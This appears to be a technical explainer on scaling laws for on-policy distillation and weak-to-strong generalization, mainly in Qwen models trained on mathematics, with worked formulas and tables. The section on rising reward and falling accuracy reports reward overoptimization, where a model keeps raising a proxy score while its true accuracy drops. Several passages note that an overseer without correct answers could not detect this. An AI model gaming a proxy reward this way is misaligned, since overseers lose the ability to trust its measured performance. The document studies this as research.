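For one family of models working on mathematics, a short formula predicts a student's best score with a typical error of about two percentage points. The formula requires the teacher's score as well as the sizes of both models. Bao, Li and colleagues fitted it in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, where students learned by the same method from smaller, equal and larger teachers. Unlike the law for pretraining distillation, this formula can predict that a student will outperform its teacher. Experiments with other models suggest the formula predicts this outcome too often.

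### Five model sizes and 25 pairs

Bao and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They trained all five to follow instructions, then made a teacher of each size by reinforcement learning on 14,800 problems from two benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). In this training, a model writes solutions and learns from whether its final answers are correct.

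The students were copies of the same five models without the reinforcement learning. Every teacher taught every student once, which gives ten weak-to-strong pairs, five pairs of equal size and ten strong-to-weak pairs. The students practised on the same problems as the teachers, but their only training signal came from the teacher. They were graded against the correct answers to about 6,300 other problems.

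### How on-policy distillation works

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it.

1. The student writes a solution to a problem.
2. For each token in the solution, the teacher computes the probability that it would have written that token at that point.
3. The token's reward is ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability). Training makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely.

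If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 10%, the reward is ln(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6. If the teacher gives it 80%, the reward is about +0.5.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains the method with chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Off-policy training, in which the student learns from text the teacher wrote, is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach who grades each of the beginner's own moves.

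The coach in this comparison does not check the result. In one of the guide's examples, a student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalises the tokens that start the wrong reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer follows predictably from what the student has already written.

The average reward, with its sign reversed, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the student from the teacher. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero when they are identical. Training reduces the student's divergence from the teacher. To measure how much the student has changed, Bao and colleagues also track its divergence from its own starting point. Suppose the starting model gives two possible next tokens a probability of 50% each:

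| Probabilities after training | KL from the start | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 65% and 35% | 0.046 | 0.21 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.193 | 0.44 |

Doubling a shift in the probabilities roughly quadruples KL but only doubles its square root. The square root therefore works like a distance, and Bao and colleagues use it in place of the number of training steps.

### A steady phase, then a noisy one

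In all 25 runs, accuracy at first rose almost linearly with the square root of KL. Lines fitted to the first 30 measurements explained between 93% and 99% of the variation. An increase of 0.1 in the square root of KL added about 2 percentage points in the slowest run (the 14B student under the 0.5B teacher) and about 7 in the fastest (the 1.5B student under a teacher of its own size).

Bao and colleagues prove that, while changes to the student's parameters are small, its accuracy must rise or fall in proportion to the square root of KL, whatever the teacher is like. This is because a small parameter change affects accuracy in proportion to its size, and KL in proportion to its size squared. Plotted against the square root of KL, accuracy therefore starts as a straight line. The line's slope and length depend on the teacher and student, and the proof doesn't give the length.

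Nine runs dropped below their line before they ended. The steady phase typically lasted until the square root of KL reached about 0.3. After that, some students improved more slowly, some levelled off and some got worse. For each size of student, the smallest teacher produced the clearest decline. Bao and colleagues looked for a formula for where accuracy peaks but did not find one, so their law predicts a student's peak accuracy but not when to stop training.

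### Rising reward and falling accuracy

Wherever accuracy fell, the teacher's average reward for the student's text kept rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured the same pattern in RLHF. Overoptimization, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it, is the regime in which a higher score on a stand-in measure means a lower true score. Human ratings were too expensive for the 2022 experiment, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels, and a language model then trained to please one of the smaller models. The small model's score kept climbing, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted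 the large model's score with

true score = d × (α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of KL from the start, and α and β are constants. α stayed about the same for reward models of all sizes. β, which sets how strongly the curve bends down, changed smoothly with size, so they could predict the peak. A larger language model did not exploit the reward model more. With 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the true score peaked at nearly the same KL, and the gap between the two scores was almost the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

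The formula did not fit the distillation runs, whose later phases had no common shape. Overoptimization also may not be the right diagnosis. A student that copies a weaker teacher, as large students eventually did in pretraining distillation, will also show rising reward and falling accuracy. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that a decline may be mere copying and that telling the two apart would require tracking the reward on a fixed set of problems. They tracked it on the student's training text, which kept changing. Under either explanation, the decline cannot be detected from the reward.

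Thinking Machines Lab calls this kind of reward "unhackable", but only in the sense that a good score always means behaviour the teacher favours. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compared the probabilities teachers gave to correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. On some tasks, the teacher gave the incorrect solution the higher probability more than half the time, and doubling the teacher's size reduced that share by only a few percentage points. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found a more useful signal: two teachers scored a correct solution above an incorrect one in about three of four comparisons.

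### The law for the student's best score

The formula predicts the student's remaining error at its peak:

1 − G = 0.97 × S^(−0.30) × T^(0.27) × (1 − G_T)^(0.95)

G is the student's best accuracy during training, and S is its size in billions of parameters. T is the teacher's size, capped at S, and G_T is the accuracy of the teacher of size T. For a 3B student with a 14B teacher, T is 3 and G_T is the accuracy of the 3B teacher.

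The 0.5B teacher scored 39.8%. The table works out the prediction for two of its students:

| | 14B student | 3B student |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| S^(−0.30) | 0.453 | 0.719 |
| T^(0.27), with T = 0.5 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| (1 − 0.398)^(0.95) | 0.617 | 0.617 |
| Predicted error (product of the four) | 22.5% | 35.7% |
| Predicted accuracy | 77.5% | 64.3% |
| Observed accuracy | 77.7% | 61.4% |

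The prediction is almost exact for the 14B student and about 3 points too high for the 3B student. The exponent on S partly reflects the higher scores that larger students start with. The exponent 0.95 means the student's error is nearly proportional to the teacher's.

To test the law, Bao and colleagues left out all pairs with a given student or teacher size, refitted the law to the rest and predicted the missing pairs' results. The typical error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 3.4 points for a law that used only the two sizes and 2.6 points for one that used the teacher's score but not its size. When they left out the largest students, the full law predicted their scores to within 0.6 points, but this extrapolation only doubled the student's size, from 7 to 14 billion parameters.

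Leaving out the 14B teachers gave a similarly small error of 0.7 points, but this is a weaker test than it looks because the student was smaller than 14B in four of those five pairs. For those four, the formula replaced the 14B teacher with a teacher of the student's size, which was already in the data.

G is also the highest of many measurements against correct answers, so a developer without those answers could not tell which version of the student reaches it.

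A second formula, for the slope of the steady phase, is much less reliable. For the 14B student under the 0.5B teacher, it predicts a slope of nearly 0.3, but the measured slope was 0.175. Bao and colleagues recommend it only as a rough summary of how weaker teachers slow the student's learning.

### Why teachers larger than the student add little

The formula caps T at the student's size because larger teachers stopped helping small students and sometimes harmed them. The 0.5B student reached 40.8% under the 3B teacher, 39.0% under the 7B teacher and 37.7% under the 14B teacher. The 3B student did better with a teacher of its own size than with the 7B teacher. The law does not capture these losses because, for a given student, the cap makes it predict the same result for every teacher at or above the student's size. This affects the ten strong-to-weak pairs among the 25 tested.

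Busbridge and colleagues had found a similar capacity gap in pretraining. *SOD* (2026) reports one for on-policy distillation with the newer Qwen3 models, where a 0.6B student had lower average accuracy with a 14B teacher than with a 4B teacher. It attributes this to a larger mismatch between student and teacher, which makes the teacher's scores less reliable on the student's text.

Li, Zuo and colleagues show that a student's result depends on more than size. They took a 1.5B reasoning model as the student and gave it two teachers. The first was the same 1.5B model after additional reinforcement learning. The second, a 7B model from the student's own training pipeline, scored slightly higher. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to the 1.5B teacher but gained nothing from the 7B teacher.

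Li, Zuo and colleagues then used the improved 1.5B model as the student. Although the 7B teacher scored slightly higher than this student, learning from it lowered the student's performance to about the level it had before its additional training. Using the student's own earlier version as the teacher had the same effect. They conclude that, to help a student, a teacher must have learned something that the student's training did not already cover.

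The two models also need to assign high probability to similar tokens. In successful runs, the overlap between their most likely tokens grew from 72% to 91%, while in failing runs it barely changed. A teacher's benchmark score doesn't show whether either condition is met.

### Why a smaller teacher can be better at the same score

Because the exponent on T is positive, the law predicts that if two teachers have equal scores, the larger one will produce the worse student. This effect is usually hidden because larger teachers also score higher. Among the fully trained teachers, size and score were so closely correlated (−0.9999) that no fit could separate their effects. Bao and colleagues therefore added five runs from distillation chains, in which each teacher had itself learned from a smaller model and scored lower than usual for its size.

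They then tested the prediction on a run they had not used in the fit. The student had 7 billion parameters. One teacher was the finished 1.5B model, and the other was a 3B model from early in its reinforcement learning.

| | 1.5B teacher, finished | 3B teacher, early version |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's score | 63.6% | 66.0% |
| Student, predicted from the two sizes | 77.0% | 79.5% |
| Student, predicted from its size and the teacher's score | 75.6% | 76.3% |
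| Student, predicted by the full law | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Student, observed | 77.5% | 73.8% |

The full law was within half a point both times and was the only one to rank the teachers correctly. This is the best evidence for the law, although it comes from a single new run. The 3.7-point difference is large compared with the sampling error of about half a point on 6,300 problems.

The two teachers also differ in more than size. Before reinforcement learning, the 1.5B model scored about 40% and the 3B model a little over 50%. They reached similar scores after the smaller one gained about 24 points from this training and the larger one about 13. If a student mainly picks up what reinforcement learning taught the teacher, the smaller teacher had more to pass on. That would fit the results of Li, Zuo and colleagues, and it would mean that T in the formula partly stands for how much the teacher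 had learned rather than its size.

### Do the two models' limits multiply or add?

Bao and colleagues compared two ways to combine the sizes, leaving out the teacher's score:

multiplicative: error = A × S^(−α) × T^(−β)

additive: error = A × S^(−α) + B × T^(−β)

In the multiplicative form, doubling the student's size removes the same fraction of the error under any teacher, about a fifth with an exponent near −0.3. In the additive form, the term with T remains no matter how large the student becomes, so a weak teacher sets a minimum error, which would be worse for oversight.

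The table gives the typical prediction error in percentage points.

| Pairs left out of the fit | Multiplicative | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| Each student size in turn | 1.81 | 1.97 |
| Each teacher size in turn | 1.60 | 1.76 |
| 14B students | 0.64 | 1.50 |
| 14B teachers | 0.75 | 1.06 |

The multiplicative form predicted slightly better every time. Even for the 14B students, where the difference is largest, the uncertainty ranges overlap widely (0.3 to 2.3 points against 0.7 to 3.6). When Bao and colleagues added a constant minimum error to the multiplicative form, its fitted value was zero.

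The largest student was only 28 times the size of the smallest, and a small floor can easily be missed over such a range. Taken literally, the full law implies that a student with a trillion parameters would reach about 94% under the 0.5B teacher, but nobody has tested a student close to that size.

### Training on the teacher's own text

Developers often prepare a student for on-policy distillation by first training it on the teacher's solutions. This "cold start" makes the student behave more like the teacher. Bao and colleagues tried it with one pass over the teacher's answers to 20,000 prompts, followed by the usual on-policy training. With the 0.5B teacher, the cold start lowered the 3B student's best score by 6.6 points, the 7B student's by 15.7 and the 14B student's by 19.4.

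The loss occurred in the cold start, a single pass that lowered the 14B student's score by 32 points, to near its teacher's 39.8%. The on-policy phase then recovered only part of it. Students that trained on the teacher's text alone also did worse than those that learned on-policy. The gap was 28.4 points for the 14B student with the 0.5B teacher, but less than one point when the two models were the same size.

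Li, Zuo and colleagues found the opposite in a strong-to-weak pair. Their 1.7B student did better throughout training when it first learned from 200,000 solutions by a 4B teacher. The two results are compatible because imitating a teacher's text moves the student towards the teacher's level, which helps a weaker student and hurts a stronger one. When the student writes the text itself, a weak teacher can only adjust what the student already does, so the student keeps much more of its ability.

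### Where the law may not hold

In all ten weak-to-strong pairs, the student's best score was higher than its teacher's. Students in other studies have scored below their teachers. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an 8B Qwen3 student reached 46.5% on competition mathematics after training under a 4B teacher that scored 48.8%. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports 42.3% for the student and 44.7% for the teacher in a similar setup.

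For the pair from Yu and colleagues, the law would predict about 60%. Their problems are harder, so the constants may not carry over. But the law also predicts that an 8B student will beat a 4B teacher at almost any teacher score, and here the student did not. Part of the discrepancy may come from the choice of checkpoint, since Yu and colleagues trained for a fixed 100 steps and Bao and colleagues report the best point of each run.

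In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a 7B student's score on a mathematics competition fell from 56.7% to about 50% after it learned from a 1.5B teacher that scored 51.3%. All three groups got better results when the student learned from the difference between the teacher before and after reinforcement learning, instead of from the teacher itself.

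The choice of Qwen is a further reason for caution. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a dispute over Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model related to those Bao and colleagues used. Training it with random rewards raised its accuracy on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could complete the rest exactly for about 55% of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for about 4%.

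*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same Qwen model on newly generated problems and found that only correct rewards produced steady gains. The cause is still disputed, and nobody has shown that the general Qwen2.5 models know the MATH problems equally well. But if they do, even a poor teacher could elicit memorized answers, and the law would overstate what weak supervision can achieve on new problems.

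The students' answers were also short, limited to about 2,000 tokens. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that on-policy distillation worked best with limits of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens and tended to become unstable at 10,000 or more. When they had the teacher take over a solution after the student had written 1,000 tokens, its continuation was correct 37 percentage points more often than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the advantage was only 2 points. A teacher's scores are less reliable when most of the text is unfamiliar to it, so the law may not extend to long reasoning or to agents that work through many steps.

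Bao and colleagues ran each pair only once, so they can't say how much a result would change with a different random seed. *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback* (2026) used three seeds for each of four Qwen3 sizes. The teacher was the student itself with extra information in its prompt, and the student's gain was about 1.5 times the initial gap between the two. This law uses a measurement from the start of training and doesn't require model sizes, but it is based on four data points.

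The software setup can matter as much as the seed. In early weak-to-strong runs, Bao and colleagues saw no decline after the peak. When they switched to software that stored the optimizer's numbers with higher precision, the same recipes reliably produced a decline. They suspect that rounding had hidden the decline earlier.

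## How much of the student's gain comes from the weak teacher?

A weak teacher usually contributes less than the final scores suggest. A student can finish above its teacher because the teacher's signal improved it, or because it was already better before training. In the on-policy distillation experiments on mathematics, the largest student started 33 percentage points ahead of the weakest teacher and then gained only 5. Three methods published between July and September 2026 produce larger gains from weak teachers by passing on to the student what changed in the teacher during its own training. Theoretical work from the same year attributes the gains to knowledge the student acquired in pretraining, and predicts failure where that knowledge is missing.

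### Gain over the teacher and gain over the starting point

PGR compares the student's final score with the teacher's. Another ratio compares it with the student's own score before the teacher trained it:

share of own room recovered = (student score − student's starting score) / (strong ceiling − student's starting score)

The two ratios can differ widely, as two pairs from *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* show. The paper doesn't report either ratio, but both can be calculated from the peaks and gains it lists. The ceiling in this table is the student's best score under any teacher. Students taught by a teacher of their own size scored within half a point of what reinforcement learning on correct answers achieves.

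| | 14B student, 0.5B teacher | 7B student, 1.5B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 39.8% | 63.6% |
| Student before training | 72.6% | 61.5% |
| Student at its peak | 77.7% | 77.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 87.3% | 81.9% |
| PGR | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Share of own room recovered | 0.35 | 0.78 |

The students finished with almost the same score and similar PGRs. But the 7B student started 2 points below its teacher and gained 16 points, while the 14B student gained 5. If the 14B student had learned nothing, its PGR would still have been 0.69.

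The trend with student size also depends on the measure. The next table shows results for four students paired with the 0.5B teacher. For the two smallest students, the ceiling is the score the same model reached through reinforcement learning.

| Student | Start | Peak | PGR | Share of own room recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 38.8% | 53.0% | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 3B | 53.2% | 61.4% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
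| 7B | 61.0% | 72.7% | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 14B | 72.6% | 77.7% | 0.80 | 0.35 |

Measured by PGR, the same weak teacher works better with larger students. The last column shows no such improvement, and its value is lowest for the largest student. PGR also rose with student size on the 2023 language tasks. The reason may be similar, since the largest models came close to their fine-tuned accuracy on many of those tasks after seeing only five examples.

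Bao and colleagues also fitted a law to the students' scores before any distillation:

error before training = 0.682 × S^(−0.326)

After training under a fixed teacher, the student's error scales as its size to the power −0.30. Doubling the student's size therefore removes about 19% of the error after training, compared with about 20% before. The measured scores are consistent with this. Between the 1.5B and the 14B student, the starting error falls by a factor of 2.2, and the error after training under the 0.5B teacher falls by a factor of 2.1. At each size, training under this teacher removed between a sixth and a third of the student's starting error.

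So most of the improvement with student size was there before the teacher had any effect. The small difference between the two exponents means little, because when Bao and colleagues predicted the 14B model's starting score from the smaller models alone, they were off by 4 points.

Even the student's gain over its starting point may not come from the teacher's information. A related Qwen mathematics model improved when trained with random rewards, so some of the gain might appear under almost any training. Bao and colleagues did not include a control run with an uninformative teacher, which would have shown how much of the gain occurs without useful information from the teacher.

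### Rewarding what changed in the teacher

Ordinary on-policy distillation pulls the student towards the teacher's final behaviour, which includes everything the small model does badly. A contrast objective instead compares two versions of the teacher, one from before its reinforcement learning and one from after:

reward for a token = ln(probability after) − ln(probability before)

A penalty keeps the student close to its own starting point. Suppose that at some point in a solution a model can either check the last step or move on:

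| | Check the step | Move on |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher before reinforcement learning | 10% | 90% |
| Teacher after reinforcement learning | 30% | 70% |
| Student at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Student's target, ordinary distillation | 30% | 70% |
| Student's target, contrast objective | 79% | 21% |

Reinforcement learning tripled the teacher's probability of checking and multiplied its probability of not checking by 0.78. With a penalty weight of 1, the contrast objective applies the same two factors to the student's probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%. Ordinary distillation would instead make the student check less often than before, even though the teacher's training showed that checking helps.

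Feng and colleagues justify the method with a known identity. If reinforcement learning includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, then the best possible result satisfies

ln(probability after / probability before) = reward / β − a constant

where the probabilities are for whole answers and the constant is the same for all answers to one prompt. The two versions of the teacher together therefore contain the reward that trained it, up to an unknown scale. This holds exactly only if training included the penalty and reached the optimum. Bao and colleagues trained their teachers without any such penalty and still got better results from a contrast objective, so the method doesn't depend on recovering the reward exactly.

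### What the contrast objective achieved

Direct-OPD, Feng and colleagues' method, is a demanding test because two of its students started out better than the teacher. Reinforcement learning had raised the 1.5B teacher's score from 28.5% to 51.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Direct-OPD raised a 7B student's score from 56.7% to 63.1% and a 4B student's from 72.5% to 77.6%. Ordinary distillation from the same teacher had made the 7B student worse. On the 2025 competition, the 7B student gained 8.3 points and the 4B student gained 3.2. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a 5-point gain is one or two problems, although Feng and colleagues averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

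The student in these runs saw no correct answers, but the teacher had learned from them. In effect, the small model turns correct answers into a signal for a larger one, using less compute than training the larger one directly. On the same hardware, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours for a 1.5B model and 320 hours for a 7B model, and the transfer added about 4 hours on a quarter of that hardware. For the same number of steps, training the small model and transferring the change gave the 7B model a higher score than training it directly. Bao and colleagues found that direct reinforcement learning eventually beat every variant with a weak teacher. The two results are compatible if the advantage of transfer lies mainly in speed.

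Bao and colleagues tried a contrast objective on 17 of their pairs. In nine of the ten weak-to-strong pairs, the student gained more than under ordinary distillation, and the benefit was largest with the 0.5B teacher:

| Student of the 0.5B teacher | Gain, ordinary distillation | Gain, contrast objective |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8.2 points | 12.4 points |
| 7B | 11.7 points | 13.1 points |
| 14B | 5.1 points | 6.7 points |

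The two methods performed about equally well when teacher and student were the same size, which fits the explanation that the contrast objective helps by leaving out the small model's limitations. But even with the contrast objective, the 14B student recovered a little under half of its own room for improvement. The fitted exponent on student size was −0.34, again close to its value before training.

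The method can fail when the student writes text that neither version of the teacher would have written, because both probabilities are then tiny and their ratio can be large for no good reason. Feng and colleagues think this is why training on answers of 6,000 tokens gave worse results than stopping at 2,000. The best penalty strength also differed from pair to pair, and a higher reward sometimes went with a lower score. They therefore made the penalty adjust automatically during training, but like everyone else, they judged the result by its accuracy on problems with known answers.

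### Where the correct answers come in

Yu and colleagues built a similar method, W2S-OPD, which adds the difference between two weak models to the student's own starting model and uses the sum as the teacher. They tried three kinds of difference with the same 8B student, which averaged 17.0% on four sets of competition problems before training.

| The two weak models | Where correct answers enter | Student after training |
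|---|---|---|
| A 4B model after and before reinforcement learning | The teacher's own training | 51.8% |
| A 4B model and a 0.6B model | Nowhere in the training signal | 23.0% |
| A 4B model given a correct hint and a wrong one | The hints | 18.4% |

The second row is closest to an overseer's situation. Both weak models scored below the student (14.9% and 1.7%), and nobody needed to check answers to construct the signal. The student still gained 6 points, which is evidence that the difference between two poor supervisors can help improve a stronger student. However, it gained 11 points on one set of problems and only 1.4 on another.

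The gain in the first row is almost six times as large, and in that row training on correct answers had raised the 4B model from 14.9% to 48.8%. A teacher like this is small but carries information that a human supervising a superhuman model would lack. Access to correct answers doesn't guarantee a large gain, though, since the hints also contained them and helped least.

The first row also shows how a low starting score can exaggerate the teacher's contribution. Yu and colleagues ran their student, an 8B Qwen3 model, without its extended reasoning mode, and it scored 26.1% on the 2024 AIME before training and 68.9% after. In the experiments of Feng and colleagues, a Qwen3 model half that size scored 72.5% on the same competition before any distillation, most likely because it was using that mode. Much of the 8B student's gain may therefore come from reasoning at length, which the model could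 already do before training. Its score on graduate-level science questions also suggests this, since it rose from 38.9% to 56.5% after training on mathematics alone.

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) relies less on the teacher and more on correct answers. The student learns by reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, and the teacher only changes the size of some of the student's learning steps.

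1. The student writes solutions, the checker grades them, and the grades determine how the student's probabilities should change.
2. The teacher's versions from before and after its own training give a direction of change at each point in the text.
3. The method multiplies the part of the student's update that lies along this direction by up to 1.5 and leaves the rest alone.

The multiplication also applies when the checker and the teacher push the student in opposite directions, though in that case it is phased in gradually. The teacher can speed the student up but cannot pull it towards an answer the checker rejects.

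An 8B student trained with a 4B teacher averaged 51.9% on competition mathematics, compared with 39.4% for a student trained with reinforcement learning alone and 38.7% for the teacher. On four kinds of logic puzzle, the corresponding averages were 55.2%, 41.8% and 44.7%. The students' scores are averaged over five points during training, so a student that learns faster scores higher even if both end up at the same level.

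Park and colleagues also compared the three contrast methods on one mathematics benchmark and two kinds of puzzle:

| Training method | Student trained on correct answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy reverse distillation | Yes | 60.8% |
| W2S-OPD | No | 49.2% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Yes | 45.4% |
| Direct-OPD | No | 37.8% |

Park and colleagues took the settings for W2S-OPD and Direct-OPD from the original papers. Both methods are sensitive to these settings, so the ranking might change with tuning. Still, W2S-OPD did better on this measure than reinforcement learning with a checker, even though the W2S-OPD student never saw a correct answer.

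For oversight, on-policy reverse distillation is the weakest of the three tests. In one experiment with a small student, most answers were so bad that the checker gave them all the same grade. That left no update for the method to enlarge, and the student stayed below 20%, while ordinary distillation reached 40.5%. If nobody could check the answers, there would normally be no update to enlarge. The teacher's influence also faded during ordinary runs, as the student's updates aligned less and less with the teacher's direction.

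In another experiment by Park and colleagues, on a puzzle about coloured cubes, training had made the teacher's answers much shorter as well as better. The student learned to shorten its answers too, and its score stalled at 52.5%. When the researchers instead used a "before" version of the teacher that already gave shorter answers, the student reached 89.5%. Any contrast objective passes on whatever training changed in the teacher, including side effects. The researchers could see that something had gone wrong because they had the correct answers.

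### Knowledge that does not show in the starting score

A model can contain information useful for a task and still do badly on it before training. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a theorem about such a student. In their setup, each input is a list of d numbers, and its true score is a sum of contributions from several tasks. Each task depends on the input only through a single direction, that is, one weighted sum of the d numbers.

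The student is a two-layer neural network. For each task, pretraining has given it an s-dimensional subspace that contains the right direction, but has not identified the direction itself. The teacher is a small network that has nearly learned the direction for one task and has learned nothing about the others. The student generates inputs, almost all from the subspace for the teacher's task, and trains on a transformed version of the teacher's scores.

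Awano and Suzuki prove that the student finds the direction after a number of examples that grows as s^(3/2), apart from logarithmic factors. This number hardly depends on d, the full number of dimensions. They compare this with standard fine-tuning on correct labels, with inputs from the whole space, which needs about d^(p−1) examples, where p is greater than 2 and measures how well hidden the direction is.

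A simulation tested this with d = 1,024, s = 128 and p = 4. After 10,000 examples from the weak teacher, the neurons that could learn the task had an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, where 1 is perfect. Standard fine-tuning had not reached that alignment after 20 million examples. It had also damaged the student's knowledge of a second, related task, which training on the weak teacher's examples left intact.

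Besides using different labels, the two procedures differ in which inputs the student sees and how the labels are transformed. These two differences explain why the student needs fewer examples with weak labels, so the result doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones. The student needs few examples because it can already identify the features relevant to the task.

In the theorem, the student surpasses the teacher by learning the teacher's task while keeping other abilities that the teacher never had. Its guaranteed accuracy on that task is limited by the teacher's error and by how many inputs fall outside the smaller space. In the 2023 experiments, by contrast, students answered more questions correctly than their teachers on the same task. The theorem's proof covers only the first of the network's two layers and requires the score for the teacher's task to stay the same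 when that task's weighted sum changes sign.

### What happens when the knowledge is missing

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student with only one direction to find. They model pretraining as finding the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If that direction is close enough to the one the task depends on, the student starts in a region where training on weak labels brings it closer to the truth. Apart from a small term that vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, its expected error is at most

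k × (largest starting error in the region) + (1 − k) × floor

where k shrinks from 1 as training continues. The floor contains a term for random noise and a term 2φ²/μ². φ is the most that the teacher's mistakes can distort an update on average, and μ describes how strongly correct labels would pull the student towards the right direction. The student improves and then stalls, and doubling the teacher's distortion quadruples its part of the floor. Whether the student ends up better than the teacher depends on how far from the truth the teacher is.

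In the three worked examples, the region is guaranteed to extend only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the right direction, depending on the example. In simulations, students succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away.

Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction, which in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to the correct one. Adapting an earlier theorem, Yao and colleagues show that such a student makes practically no progress on hard tasks, even with correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The student then finishes below its weak teacher, and a better teacher would not help.

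Yao and colleagues tested whether language models behave this way, using 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved at different points in pretraining. Each version learned to predict human preferences from labels produced by its teacher, a finished model with about 1 billion parameters. The earliest versions, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat the teacher. Performance improved with later versions and then levelled off.

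These results fit the theory but are a weak test of it. An early version of a large model may be worse than a finished small one, which would make the teacher the stronger of the two. Yao and colleagues also found that students did better when a linear classifier could extract the relevant concept from the pretrained model. For Pythia on harmlessness data, how well the classifier did this explained about 90% of the variation in student performance. But the students were themselves linear classifiers on top of the same frozen models, so a close match is expected.

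Gains can also come from sources other than pretrained knowledge. In the pretraining experiments, students that started from scratch temporarily outperformed their teachers, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge other theoretical settings where this can happen. They claim that pretraining is what makes the effect reliable in language models.

If weak supervision works by bringing out knowledge the student already has, a poor result has two possible causes, which call for different remedies. The labels may be too misleading, or the student may lack the knowledge. Researchers can tell which by training the same model on correct answers and checking whether it still fails. An overseer without correct answers cannot run that test. The student's score before training may not help either, because a model with the latent knowledge may start out no better than one without it.

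## Can weak supervision change how fast error falls, or only its level?

In simple mathematical models, weak supervision can change the exponent, which sets how fast error falls. A student's error can fall faster than its teacher's if most of the teacher's error is random scatter and the student's training filters it out. None of the theorems gives the student a better exponent than it would get from good training on correct answers.

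Suppose a teacher's error falls as n^(−0.4), where n is the number of training examples. At a million examples, its error is 0.004. One student halves the teacher's error, to 0.002. Another student's error falls as n^(−0.6), which gives 0.00025 at a million examples. At a hundred million examples, the first student's error is still half the teacher's, while the second's is about 40 times smaller than the teacher's.

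The first student improves only the level of error. The teacher could match it with 5.7 times as much data, whatever the size of the dataset. To match the second student at a million examples, the teacher would need a billion.

### Bias, variance and random features

The theorems are about regression, where a model predicts a number and its error is the average squared distance from the right number. Three models of the same kind, trained on different samples of data, might predict 10, 12 and 14 when the right number is 10. Their average squared error would be 6.7. Of this, 4 is the squared bias, which comes from their averaging 12 instead of 10, and 2.7 is the variance, which comes from their scatter around 12.

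Ridge regression controls the balance between bias and variance with a penalty on large coefficients. A larger penalty makes the model follow its data less closely, which lowers the variance and raises the bias. "Ridgeless" regression has no penalty. When many rules fit the data exactly, it picks the one with the smallest coefficients.

A random feature model is a two-layer neural network whose first layer has fixed random weights. Training changes only the output layer, so this is still linear regression, but on the first layer's outputs. The number of random features is the model's width, and a wider model can represent more functions.

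### The gain is at least the disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result about the size of the student's gain at a single point, before any question of exponents:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement

The disagreement is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

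The proof is geometric. It treats every prediction rule as a point and defines the squared distance between two points as the average squared difference between their predictions.

1. The rules the student can learn form a convex set, which means that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The truth is in the set, and the teacher may be outside it.
2. Training moves the student to the point of the set that is closest to the teacher.
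3. Teacher, student and truth form a triangle, and its angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short step from the student towards the truth would stay in the set and come closer to the teacher, but the student is already at the closest point.
4. In such a triangle, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, as in Pythagoras' theorem. Rearranging this gives the inequality.

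The theorem holds whatever mistakes the teacher makes, but it assumes squared error, a convex set of possible student functions that contains the truth, and training that finds the exact point in that set closest to the teacher. The set is convex when fine-tuning changes only a model's last linear layer, but generally not when it changes the whole network. If the student can represent the teacher exactly, the closest point is the teacher itself, so the disagreement is zero and the student becomes a copy, as eventually happened in pretraining distillation.

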